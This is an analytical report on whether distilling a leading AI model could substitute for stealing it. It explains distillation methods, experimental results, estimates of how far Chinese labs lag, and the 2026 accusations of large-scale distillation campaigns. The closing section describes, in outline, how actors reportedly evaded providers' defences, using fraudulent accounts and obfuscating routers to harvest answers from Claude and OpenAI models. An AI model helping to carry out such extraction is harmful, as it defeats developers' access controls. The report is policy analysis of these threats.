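A cut-off does limited damage to a research programme, because the rival loses help with future work but keeps all the code and findings it has already obtained. It can also move to another provider, or fall back on a free model that, by IFP's estimate, is about eight months behind the best. A cut-off does the most damage to a rival that has reorganised its research around one provider's agents, since it may no longer have enough engineers to do the work by hand. A stolen model would be valuable to such a rival as insurance, even if it was no better than the rented one.

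### When everyone can rent the same help

Renting gives a rival no advantage over competitors who rent the same model. Epoch AI argues more generally that if a technique improves efficiency equally for both sides, a company with a tenth of its competitor's computing power still has a tenth after both adopt it. With AI research the gap could widen, because richer companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research. Epoch AI expects this to matter much more in the next few years than it did in April.

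Renting a model is a poor way to overtake a leading developer, which uses the same model or a better one and has more chips for experiments. The same is largely true of stealing a model that is already on sale. The thief would gain privacy and the freedom to retrain the model, but both the thief and its competitors could rent equally good research help. To judge what the theft would add, one should therefore compare the thief with a rival that rents the model, not with one that has no AI help.

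## How a model is distilled from another model's answers

A rival can distil a model with black-box methods, which work through any API that returns text, or with white-box methods, which usually require the teacher model's weights.

### Training on the teacher's text

In the simplest method, the rival writes a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and trains the student to reproduce them.

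A language model writes one token at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Training depends on how probable the student found the token that the teacher actually wrote. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer *y*, the student's loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

`loss = −Σ_t log p_student(y_t | x, y_before_t)`

Here `y_t` is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and `y_before_t` is the tokens before it in that answer. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the student gave it a probability of 0.01. Each training step adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more probable.

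Training a model on another model's answers is ordinary fine-tuning, the same procedure that developers use to train models on examples written by people, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Any company that can train a language model can therefore do it. DeepSeek used the written reasoning of its own R1 model to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

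As a student model improves, each further gain requires more training data. The AI company Thinking Machines trained a student with 8 billion weights on answers to 400,000 prompts, and the student then solved 60% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The company's *On-Policy Distillation* estimates that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million prompts, though that figure is extrapolated from a trend and the true number could be higher.

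A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. Van Duijn and colleagues describe small student models that learned more from a modest teacher's short reasoning than from a leading model's long, elaborate reasoning.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A rival with the weights can instead train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the possible tokens. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

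`KL(p_teacher || p_student) = Σ_v p_teacher(v) log [p_teacher(v) / p_student(v)]`

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The idea goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained small networks on the "soft targets" of larger ones. They also flattened the teacher's probabilities by dividing its raw scores by a number called the temperature, so that the student could learn more from options with low probabilities.

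Suppose the teacher assigns three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 (about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at a temperature of 2). A rival with the weights can see all three probabilities. A rival that receives only text sees one token, most likely the first, and learns nothing about the other tokens' probabilities.

If the API allowed it, the rival could ask the teacher to continue the same passage 100 times and count the results. Its estimate of the 0.2 probability would have a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, so it could easily fall anywhere between 0.12 and 0.28. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 1,600 samples for just one position in one answer.

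The rival doesn't need to estimate each probability separately. Thinking Machines points out that training on sampled text has, on average, the same objective as training on the full probabilities. The example shows why. A student that gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.89 on the teacher's tokens. A perfect copy of the teacher would still have an average loss of 0.80, because the teacher's choice is partly random. The difference of 0.09 is the KL divergence.

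The student model learns the same thing from the teacher's text as from its output probabilities, but with more noise, which a rival can reduce by collecting more answers. This applies only to text that the API returns, so collecting more answers will not recover a reasoning trace that the developer hides.

An API can also return some token probabilities along with the text. OpenAI's API has an option for this, but a user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that some GPT-5 models returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

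### Scoring the student's own writing

A student trained only on the teacher's answers has no training in recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an early error that the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation unlike any in its training and is more likely to make another. This matters most in long tasks, which include most research.

On-policy distillation deals with the problem by having the student do the writing. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, trained students on text the students had written themselves, with feedback from the teacher. In the common version that Thinking Machines uses, each token of the student's answer receives a score:

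`score_t = log p_teacher(y_t | x, y_before_t) − log p_student(y_t | x, y_before_t)`

The student now generates the answer *y*. In the example above, the first token would score +0.34, the second −0.41 and the third −0.69, so training would make the student choose the first more often and the others less often. Raising the average score reduces KL(p_student || p_teacher), which is the same measure with the two models swapped.

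Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves. In its test, on-policy distillation raised the student that had reached 60% to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. Thinking Machines estimated that this took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute that training on more text would have needed, though the estimate relies on the same extrapolation to 2 million prompts.

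Leading developers now use the method on their own models. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek and NVIDIA train separate expert models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distil them into one model.

On-policy distillation has limits even for someone who has the weights. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) found that it works only if the two models have compatible "thinking patterns" and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student, not just a higher benchmark score.

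A text-only API cannot support this method, because the rival needs the probability that the teacher assigns to text another model generated. A rival that has stolen the teacher can calculate this by running it over the text once. Theft therefore gives a rival both the model itself and a more efficient way to train students.

### The teacher as judge

A rival can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers in reinforcement learning. The student attempts a task, the teacher grades the attempt, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely, with the aim of raising the student's average grade. The teacher may also rank several answers or mark them against a list of criteria.

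A teacher model can grade a student model's attempts through a text-only API, since a grade is text. But a grade contains little information. A mark from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, however long the attempt was, and doesn't show which step went wrong. The teacher's grades are most useful for work that a program can't check, such as a research plan. If a program can test the result, the rival doesn't need them.

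The rival also needs access to the judge throughout training, because the student produces the attempts to be judged as it trains. If the developer closes the account halfway through, the rival is left with a half-trained student. A rival that trains on saved answers can continue with the ones it already has.

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the rival needs from the teacher | Does a text-only API suffice? |
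|---|---|---|---|
| Training on text | Teacher | Finished answers | Yes |
| Matching probabilities | Usually the teacher | The probability of every possible next token | No |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The probability of each token the student wrote | No |
| Teacher as judge | Student | A grade or ranking | Yes |

### Asking the teacher for advice

An automated researcher has to work through long tasks, for which on-policy distillation seems well suited. Several studies in 2026 therefore looked for ways to get its benefits from a teacher that returns only text. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, did it by letting the student ask for advice:

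1. The student attempts a task and can send the teacher a question, in its own words, whenever it chooses. The teacher replies in text but never acts.
2. If the student asked for help and the attempt succeeded, the system saves the whole record, including the questions and replies.
3. The student attempts the same task again from the beginning, without help.
4. A second copy of the student reads the saved record and scores every token of the new attempt, using the same kind of formula as on-policy distillation.

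The informed copy of the student replaces the teacher in the formula. The rival can always calculate the copy's probabilities because it has the student's weights. The student also receives rewards for completing tasks.

The main student was Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights, and the teacher was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The tasks were shopping, coding, office work, website design and a set of small machine-learning problems called AutoResearch. After training, the student's average score without help rose from 45.3 to 59.8, closing about 41% of the gap to the teacher's 80.7. The student also gained about five points on each of two outside tests of coding and command-line work.

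Luo and colleagues then removed parts of the method to find out what had produced the gain:

- Without the token scoring in step 4, the student scored only 47.5. It scored 62.4 when it could still ask the teacher, so it had learned to use help but not to do without it.
- When the student trained on records of its own unaided successes, with no teacher involved, it scored 52.1.
- When it imitated its responses from the successful attempts directly, without the scoring, it reached 55.4.
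- Deleting the teacher's replies from the saved records lowered the score from 59.8 to 56.9. Substituting replies about a different task lowered it to 54.6.

The teacher's advice evidently helped, but it accounted for only part of the improvement. An earlier method that used only task rewards reached 54.2, so a rival could have had about 60% of the 14.5-point gain without renting access to a teacher model.

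On AutoResearch, the domain closest to the work of an automated researcher, the teacher mattered more. The student's score rose from 46.1 to 55.5 with the teacher, but fell to 38.3 when it trained on task rewards alone. The paper also tested five other ways of learning from a text-only teacher, and all five left the student below its starting score. Each score comes from 128 test tasks and has a standard error of about four points, so some of the smaller declines may be due to chance, though it is unlikely that all of them are.

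### How much the probabilities add

In *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, the same research group (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment with a teacher whose token probabilities it could see. The group used on-policy distillation from Qwen3.8-27B, with the same five domains and the same students.

| | 4B student, all domains | 4B student, AutoResearch | 9B student, AutoResearch |
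|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.3 | 46.1 | 56.2 |
| Distilled through text | 59.8 | 55.5 | 57.0 |
| Distilled with token probabilities | 64.6 | 64.1 | 73.4 |

The larger student gained 17 points on AutoResearch from the teacher with visible probabilities and almost nothing from the text-only teacher. Both teachers scored 83.6 on AutoResearch, so their ability at these tasks probably doesn't explain the difference. But the teacher with visible probabilities, a Qwen model, came from the same model family as the students, which may have made it easier to learn from, and the two training methods differed in other ways. The comparison suggests that a thief could distil research skills better than a customer could.

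*ActionOPD* (Yuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage when it compared methods on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The student model, Qwen3-4B, started with a success rate of 29.2%, and the teacher's was 44.2%. Training on the teacher's text raised the student to 37.5%, and on-policy distillation with token probabilities raised it to 39.6%. The paper's own method, also called ActionOPD, needs only text and reached 40.0%.

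With 100 test tasks, those differences are too small to rank the methods. The student trained on text was the most consistent, succeeding in all four attempts on 19.2% of tasks, compared with 17.5% for the student trained on token probabilities and 14.2% for the one trained with ActionOPD. Token probabilities may matter less when the teacher is only moderately better than the student, as it was here.

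### Rewarding the same decision

ActionOPD compares the two models' actions, regardless of wording. At each step of a task, the student generates four possible actions and the teacher, in the same situation, generates three. A program checks whether any of the student's actions are equivalent to the teacher's, using a language model where the wording differs. For example, two requests for the weather in Paris match even if they list the city and temperature unit in a different order.

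An invalid action by the student scores −1, and a valid action that matches none of the teacher's three proposals scores 0. An action that matches one proposal scores 1, plus 0.25 for each further match. If the teacher proposes A, A and B, for example, the student scores 1.25 for A and 1 for B. The student then carries out one of its highest-scoring actions, and the process repeats.

Distilling a model from another model's answers doesn't require the two models to divide text into tokens in the same way, though on-policy distillation usually does. A rival can therefore choose the best teacher on the market, whichever company made it.

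Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 6,697 tasks that involved using software tools, each with two different teachers, and tested them on four benchmarks that were not part of the training:

| Student | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Teacher's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.7-Flash | 30.8 | 35.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.8 | 37.7 | 71.2 |
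| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.7-Flash | 35.6 | 39.0 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.6 | 40.0 | 71.2 |

The students gained 3.3 to 6.9 points on average, which closed only 11 to 17% of the gap to the teacher. This test was harder than the one in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, where students were trained and tested on the same kinds of task. The better teacher produced the better student at both sizes.

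A student can gain more when it trains for the kind of task it will face. In *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026), Qwen3-4B's success rate at operating everyday apps rose from 7% to 35% after it was trained only on the actions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Writing the lessons down

A rival may not need to train the student at all. In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) had a teacher and a student attempt the same tasks, then gave the records to a third model, which compared them in pairs and wrote up to three general lessons from each pair, such as a check that the teacher made and the student skipped. Another step merged the lessons into one document of instructions, which the student read before each new task, without any change to its weights.

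A document of lessons from a teacher model closed most of the gap between the teacher's score and the student's. On a test of spreadsheet editing, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 28.0 to 71.7 with lessons from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 79.3. That closes (71.7 − 28.0) / (79.3 − 28.0), or 85%, of the gap. Across two students, two teachers and two agent benchmarks (spreadsheets and text-based household tasks), the documents closed 83 to 95% of the gap. On chess puzzles they closed 75 to 88%.

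The method also takes little data and money. The spreadsheet document drew on only 99 tasks, and comparing the records and writing the document cost $3.28 with OpenAI's models as teacher and student. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned the Qwen student on DeepSeek's records from those tasks, it scored at most 72.3 after five passes through the data, compared with 75.5 for the student with the document. On the household tasks, though, the best fine-tuned student did slightly better than the one with the document.

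These results are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, the researchers gave the spreadsheet and household teachers written instructions to create a meaningful gap. The analyst never saw those instructions, but much of the gap was presumably procedural, and procedures are easy to put into words. Second, the analyst contributed knowledge of its own. When it saw only the Qwen student's records, its document still closed 38% of the spreadsheet gap.

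Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that written instructions cannot give a student an ability it lacks. Instructions might still help an automated AI researcher, because some research habits can be written down, such as repeating a run before believing a surprising result or checking that the baseline is fair. Choosing a promising hypothesis is much harder to put into instructions.

### How far these tasks are from research

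Most of the tasks in these experiments have little to do with AI research. Even AutoResearch covers only a small part of it. In one typical task, the agent receives a table of 2,016 house sales in Seattle and has to predict the prices of 505 other houses. It can take up to 30 actions and submits one file of predictions, which a program compares with the true prices.

The AutoResearch tasks come from a collection that Yang, Jiang and colleagues built partly from public data-science competitions (*Frontis-MA1*, 2026). Each task has a fixed question, a dataset, hidden answers and a numerical measure of success. The team removed any task that did not yield a valid score. This filter makes sense for a training set, but it excludes open-ended research, in which the researcher has to decide what to measure and nobody has the answers.

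The distillation methods would also be harder to apply to research. Communicative On-Policy Distillation saves only attempts that the task's checker marks as successful. Checking an idea for training better models takes experiment compute, so a rival short of it could check only a few attempts.

ActionOPD has a different difficulty, because it rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher. There may be only one or two sensible next steps in customer service but many in research, and Yuan and colleagues warn that a few samples may then contain hardly any matches. If ten next experiments were equally good and the teacher suggested three at random, with repeats allowed, a student that proposed one of the ten would match the teacher only 27% of the time, and the rest of its good ideas would get no reward.

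The students in the two studies by Luo and colleagues were also small, with 4 and 9 billion weights. Luo and colleagues write in both papers that nobody has tested whether the gains persist at larger sizes. A rival trying to build an automated researcher would start with a far larger student. That student could probably learn more complicated skills, but it would also know more already, so it would have less to learn from the teacher.

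## How much research ability distillation transfers

A company that distils a leading model to build a competitor works on a much larger scale than those experiments and has good reason not to publish what it gained. Outsiders have to estimate the benefit indirectly, from how much computing power distillation seems to save or how many months it seems to cut from a rival's lag behind the leader.

### The saving in compute

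In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI considered how a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up with them. Distilling the leaders' models looked more promising than copying their methods or trying to invent better ones. Epoch AI estimated that distillation could cut the computing power required for a given level of ability several-fold, though it called the evidence patchy:

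- On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 matched models that had used several times as much computing power in pre-training (the first and longest stage of training). On MATH, a set of competition problems, the saving was a factor of a hundred or more.
- Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit.
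- OpenAI's "mini" models are fast enough to suggest that they have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

These comparisons measure savings in different things (pre-training compute, data and model size), and Epoch AI was unsure how to convert one into another. The OpenAI example probably overstates what a rival could do, because OpenAI has full access to its own teacher models.

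Epoch AI doubted that distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. The enormous saving on MATH was for one narrow skill, and the saving for broad ability looked much smaller. Distilled models may also do well on the benchmarks their makers targeted but worse on other tasks. OpenAI's mini models, for example, are often worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI's tentative guess was that distillation narrows the gap several-fold without closing it. If the factor were four, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could train models as though it had 40%.

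That would not let the company run four times as many experiments. It could move chips from training to experiments, but companies such as MiniMax already use most of their chips for experiments, so they have few left to move.

### What smaller students lose

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so its students are old by now. They still show clearly how much more a student loses as it gets smaller. In the scores that Epoch AI collected, AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and the sizes count only the weights that a model uses for each token:

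| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, so a benchmark that is easy for the teacher can hide most of what a student failed to learn. The smallest student's GPQA result is worse than it looks, because guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%. The teacher beat guessing by 46.5 points and the smallest student by 8.8. The table doesn't show how the students scored before distillation, so it is unclear how much of the largest student's 62.1% came from R1.

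A student may also learn poorly from a teacher that is too far ahead of it, a problem that researchers call the capacity gap. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated earlier experiments on this problem but also tested the students before distillation. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and they trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems from teachers with 3 to 72 billion weights. Most of the students got worse. Earlier studies missed this decline because they compared distilled students only with one another. The students could already do a lot of mathematics, and imitating another model's solutions may have damaged those skills.

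Kajitsuka and colleagues then picked 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion weights, distillation reliably helped on 11 of them. Eight of those 11 showed signs of a capacity gap, meaning the smallest students learned more from the smaller teacher. But when one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's students. The stronger teacher helped mainly by solving more problems, which gave its students more correct examples, and less by explaining the solutions better.

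Most of these results come from single training runs and small tests, and none of the tasks was research. If the pattern holds for research, the best teacher would be valuable mainly because it solves problems that other models fail to solve. A rival that already has a strong model would also have to check that each batch of answers was improving that model.

Computing power limits distillation too, since a rival with few chips cannot train or run a very large student model. IFP argues that chip export controls therefore also make distillation less useful to Chinese companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that Chinese companies need a minimum amount of computing power to distil effectively.

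### An estimate of seven months

IFP also writes that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead over China, nearly doubling the present lead of about eight months. It attributes the seven-month figure to "a US industry estimate" without saying who made it or how, and the calculation does not appear to be public. It is unclear whether the figure applies to a typical Chinese company or the best one, and which abilities it covers.

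Anthropic suggests that America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped distillation and closed the loopholes in its chip controls. Adding seven months to eight gives 15, which is inside that range, but this is weak evidence because the range is wide and includes the effect of the chip controls. Companies that sell access to their models also want the government's help against copying, which gives them a reason to give high estimates of the damage.

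The seven-month figure is compatible with Epoch AI's several-fold saving. Better methods halve the computing power a model needs about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. If a rival also quadruples its training compute each year (an assumed rate), its models would improve as if its computing power grew elevenfold a year, and a three- to fivefold saving would be worth about five to eight months. This doesn't make the seven-month figure reliable, since "several-fold" was a guess too.

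### The case that distillation matters less than it did

Two researchers who train models think people exaggerate how much distillation helps. Nathan Lambert worked on Olmo 3, and Beren Millidge works at Zyphra, a company that distils other models. Both argue that distillation mainly helps a model get started, and that most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes the usual process. A company collects good answers to about a million prompts and trains its model to imitate them. The company then generates and filters more data, and finishes with extensive reinforcement learning. The imitation stage contributed much more to final performance when companies did little reinforcement learning than it does now. Lambert thinks distillation is still very useful when a company enters a field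 where the American leaders are far ahead, and gives a physics benchmark as an example.

He also doubts that the newest models are always the ones worth copying. Teams building open reasoning models have had great difficulty using the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller model often works better. Kajitsuka and colleagues do recommend much stronger teachers, but only after a test has shown that distillation helps the student at all.

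Distillation can't easily replace reinforcement learning because the student model has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February) that generating those attempts takes most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning. A rival can't avoid that computation by collecting another model's attempts.

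Beren Millidge goes further and argues that Chinese companies could manage without distillation. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without giving it any reasoning to imitate. The process was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly, but it worked. If a model rarely solves a problem, its developer can generate many attempts, train the model on the successful ones and repeat. According to Millidge, building varied practice tasks and checkers that a model cannot fool is usually harder than getting the model to succeed occasionally, and a company has to build these itself.

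IFP takes nearly the opposite view, that distillation lets Chinese companies avoid the expensive reinforcement learning behind American models. Both views are partly right. R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, and the models distilled from it gained some of the resulting ability by imitating its answers. A rival can get a useful copy this way, but would probably need its own reinforcement learning to approach the leading models.

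Sources also disagree about what Chinese companies would do without distillation. Millidge says American companies pay human experts to write out solutions, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Interconnected, a blog whose author visited most of the leading Chinese AI companies, reports that China has no full-fledged industry supplying such data. One research team had tried local suppliers and found their work poor. The author still expects losing access to distillation would be only a temporary setback, and mainly for independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax, because Alibaba and ByteDance have data from their other businesses.

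CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from an American think tank, interprets the weakness of China's data industry as a sign that Chinese companies depend on distillation, and argues that they would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worthwhile. This is a good reason to think that distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot, because collecting answers is cheap compared with training a leading model, and even a modest gain would justify the cost.

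### What a lag can show

People often use the distance between American and Chinese models as evidence about distillation. Estimates of that distance vary with the models and abilities compared. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an American model on public sale had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index of benchmarks, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. (This is a measured lag, and is unrelated to the industry estimate of what distillation contributes.)

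By Raschka's method, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* quotes a joint American and British government assessment that put K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. A model's lag in AI research could differ from both its overall lag and its lag in cyber capabilities.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and another 29 days behind by 3 December because the model had not changed. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

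All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, also describes a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. This gap is more useful for judging a theft, because it shows how long a stolen model would stay ahead of the rival's own models. It is harder to estimate, though, since it depends on the rival's future chips, staff and methods.

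Neither kind of gap shows what distillation contributed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese progress into a home-grown part and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models in research. Many combinations of these could result in a three-month lag. If distillation stopped working just as a Chinese company obtained more chips, the company's lag might not change.

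It is hard to tell how much of R1's ability came from distillation. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that R1 had temporarily reduced the American lead from 18 months to six. Distillation may explain some of that reduction, since OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models, but DeepSeek also had a strong base model and good reinforcement learning of its own. Toner (2026) warned the Senate in April against making policy as if Chinese advances rested solely on theft, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* acknowledges that benchmarks alone cannot separate distillation from domestic progress.

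The pattern of Chinese models' strengths and weaknesses is no more conclusive. According to CNAS, they come closer to American models in science and coding than on abstract puzzles. Science and coding may be easier to distil, but Chinese companies may also have concentrated on them because they are useful to customers. Settling this would require training a Chinese company's model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that such training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody outside the company has the data needed.

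### Why research may be harder to copy

Research takes much longer than answering an exam question, so each training example contains far more text. DeepSeek's examples from R1 averaged about 5,000 tokens. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 1.4 million in an eight-hour day, so an example covering a day of research, including some of what the agent reads, might come to 2 million tokens.

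Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is enough for 20 million examples of the length DeepSeek used, but only 50,000 research trajectories of 2 million tokens. Lambert's estimate for MiniMax and Moonshot together, 150 to 400 billion tokens, would be enough for 75,000 to 200,000 such trajectories. The true numbers would be smaller if these totals count the same material several times, which is possible because an agent often resends earlier parts of its work with each new request.

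A large customer could collect 50,000 trajectories in about nine working days, at a cost of roughly $21 million. This estimate assumes a rival whose 1,000 researchers use agents as heavily as OpenAI's did in October. They would generate 5,700 agent workdays of records a day, with each workday counted as one trajectory. The rival would also have the research the agents produced.

The experiments in those trajectories could be a bigger obstacle than the text. If each trajectory's experiments took 1,000 chip-hours, 50,000 trajectories would occupy about 5,700 chips for a year. At 10 chip-hours each, 57 chips would be enough, but the student would learn only from very small experiments. Methods that work at a small scale sometimes fail at a large one, and judging which will still work is an important part of AI research.

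Many of the trajectories would also end in failure. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At that rate, 17,500 of 50,000 trajectories would succeed. But most of those tasks were probably engineering. If only one in a hundred attempts at an open research problem produced something useful, the rival would have 500 successful trajectories.

Millidge's argument that a company can do without a teacher is weaker when successes are rare and each attempt takes a lot of compute. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and distillation raises its success rate to one in 20. For a mathematics problem that a program can check in seconds, the company could make the extra attempts instead of distilling. But if each attempt at a research problem needs 1,000 chip-hours of experiments, the first success would take about a million chip-hours without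 distillation and 20,000 with it. Starting from a distilled model may therefore help more in research than in the fields where reinforcement learning has worked best so far.

Judgement about which experiments to run is also hard to distil, because it takes up so little of the text. An agent might explain its choice of experiment in 200 tokens of a 2-million-token trajectory, or 0.01% of the total. Ordinary distillation gives equal weight to every token the student learns to write, so the student would mostly practise writing code and interpreting logs. A rival could extract the choices and train on them separately, and five choices per trajectory would give it 250,000 examples. But it would often not know which choices were good, because it would see only the results of the experiments the teacher chose.

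There may also be little judgement to copy yet. IFP divides the skills AI research needs into software engineering and "research taste", and finds clearer evidence of rapid progress in engineering. OpenAI's researchers also complained about their agents' judgement. A student that copied such a teacher perfectly would still need people to choose its experiments. Distillation should transfer more judgement as teachers acquire it, if developers sell access to those teachers.

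Copying the teacher's answers would not give a student the developer's own tools and records, but the student might not need them. When a rival collects trajectories from its own projects, the teacher works with the rival's code and the student learns to do the same. The rival doesn't obtain the practice tasks and automatic checkers that the developer used to train the teacher, so it would need its own to improve the student further.

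None of these studies measured whether distillation makes a model better at research in this broader sense. Luo and colleagues' AutoResearch tasks come closest, but they left the student models few decisions to make. CNAS also warns that results for problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve may not apply to problems that take 10 million.

A better test would give a large model the same open research problems before and after distillation, with the same limit on experiment compute. It would then compare how much the model's findings improved the training of other models. The test would also need a control group that received the same amount of further training without a teacher, because the student models in Luo and colleagues' study improved substantially by practising on their own.

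### Matching the teacher and passing it

A student that copies its teacher imperfectly may still end up better than the teacher. Interconnected claims that a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher, but says that the people who build the student can improve it further. In Interconnects, Lambert gives the counterexample of Anthropic's Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes much of this to distillation from versions of Opus, although he was unsure which release it was.

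A student model could outperform its teacher in several ways. If the teacher solves a problem in three attempts out of ten and the rival trains the student only on the successful ones, the student may learn to solve it more often than the teacher does. The student can also combine the strengths of several teachers, and can then improve through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. All of these methods depend on telling good work from bad, which for research usually means running more experiments.

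An automated researcher could also help its owner overtake the developer by discovering better training methods. Epoch AI argues that distillation mainly helps a company catch up and that overtaking requires new methods, but it adds that catching up makes overtaking easier.

Distillation only needs to produce a good copy to replace theft, though, because a thief also starts with the teacher's present abilities and has to improve on them with its own experiments. But the thief's copy is complete, so it includes any judgement that the teacher's text does not reveal. That advantage is small while people are still better than models at choosing experiments, because a rival's own researchers can supply the judgement the student lacks. It would grow much larger if the teacher's judgement became better than theirs.

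## The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

Between February and September 2026, American developers and officials accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and the alleged scale grew over those months.

### The accusations in order

On 12 February, OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The News reports that OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. OpenAI also wrote that the employees had developed code to automatically collect answers for distillation. DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model at the time, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual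 Property* (2026), a brief from an American think tank. Google reported a smaller case that month, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic gave much larger numbers on 23 February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is presumably one request and one reply. In April, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

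In a 10 June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign it had yet found. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports which skills it targeted.

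| Company | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Moonshot | February | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | June | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

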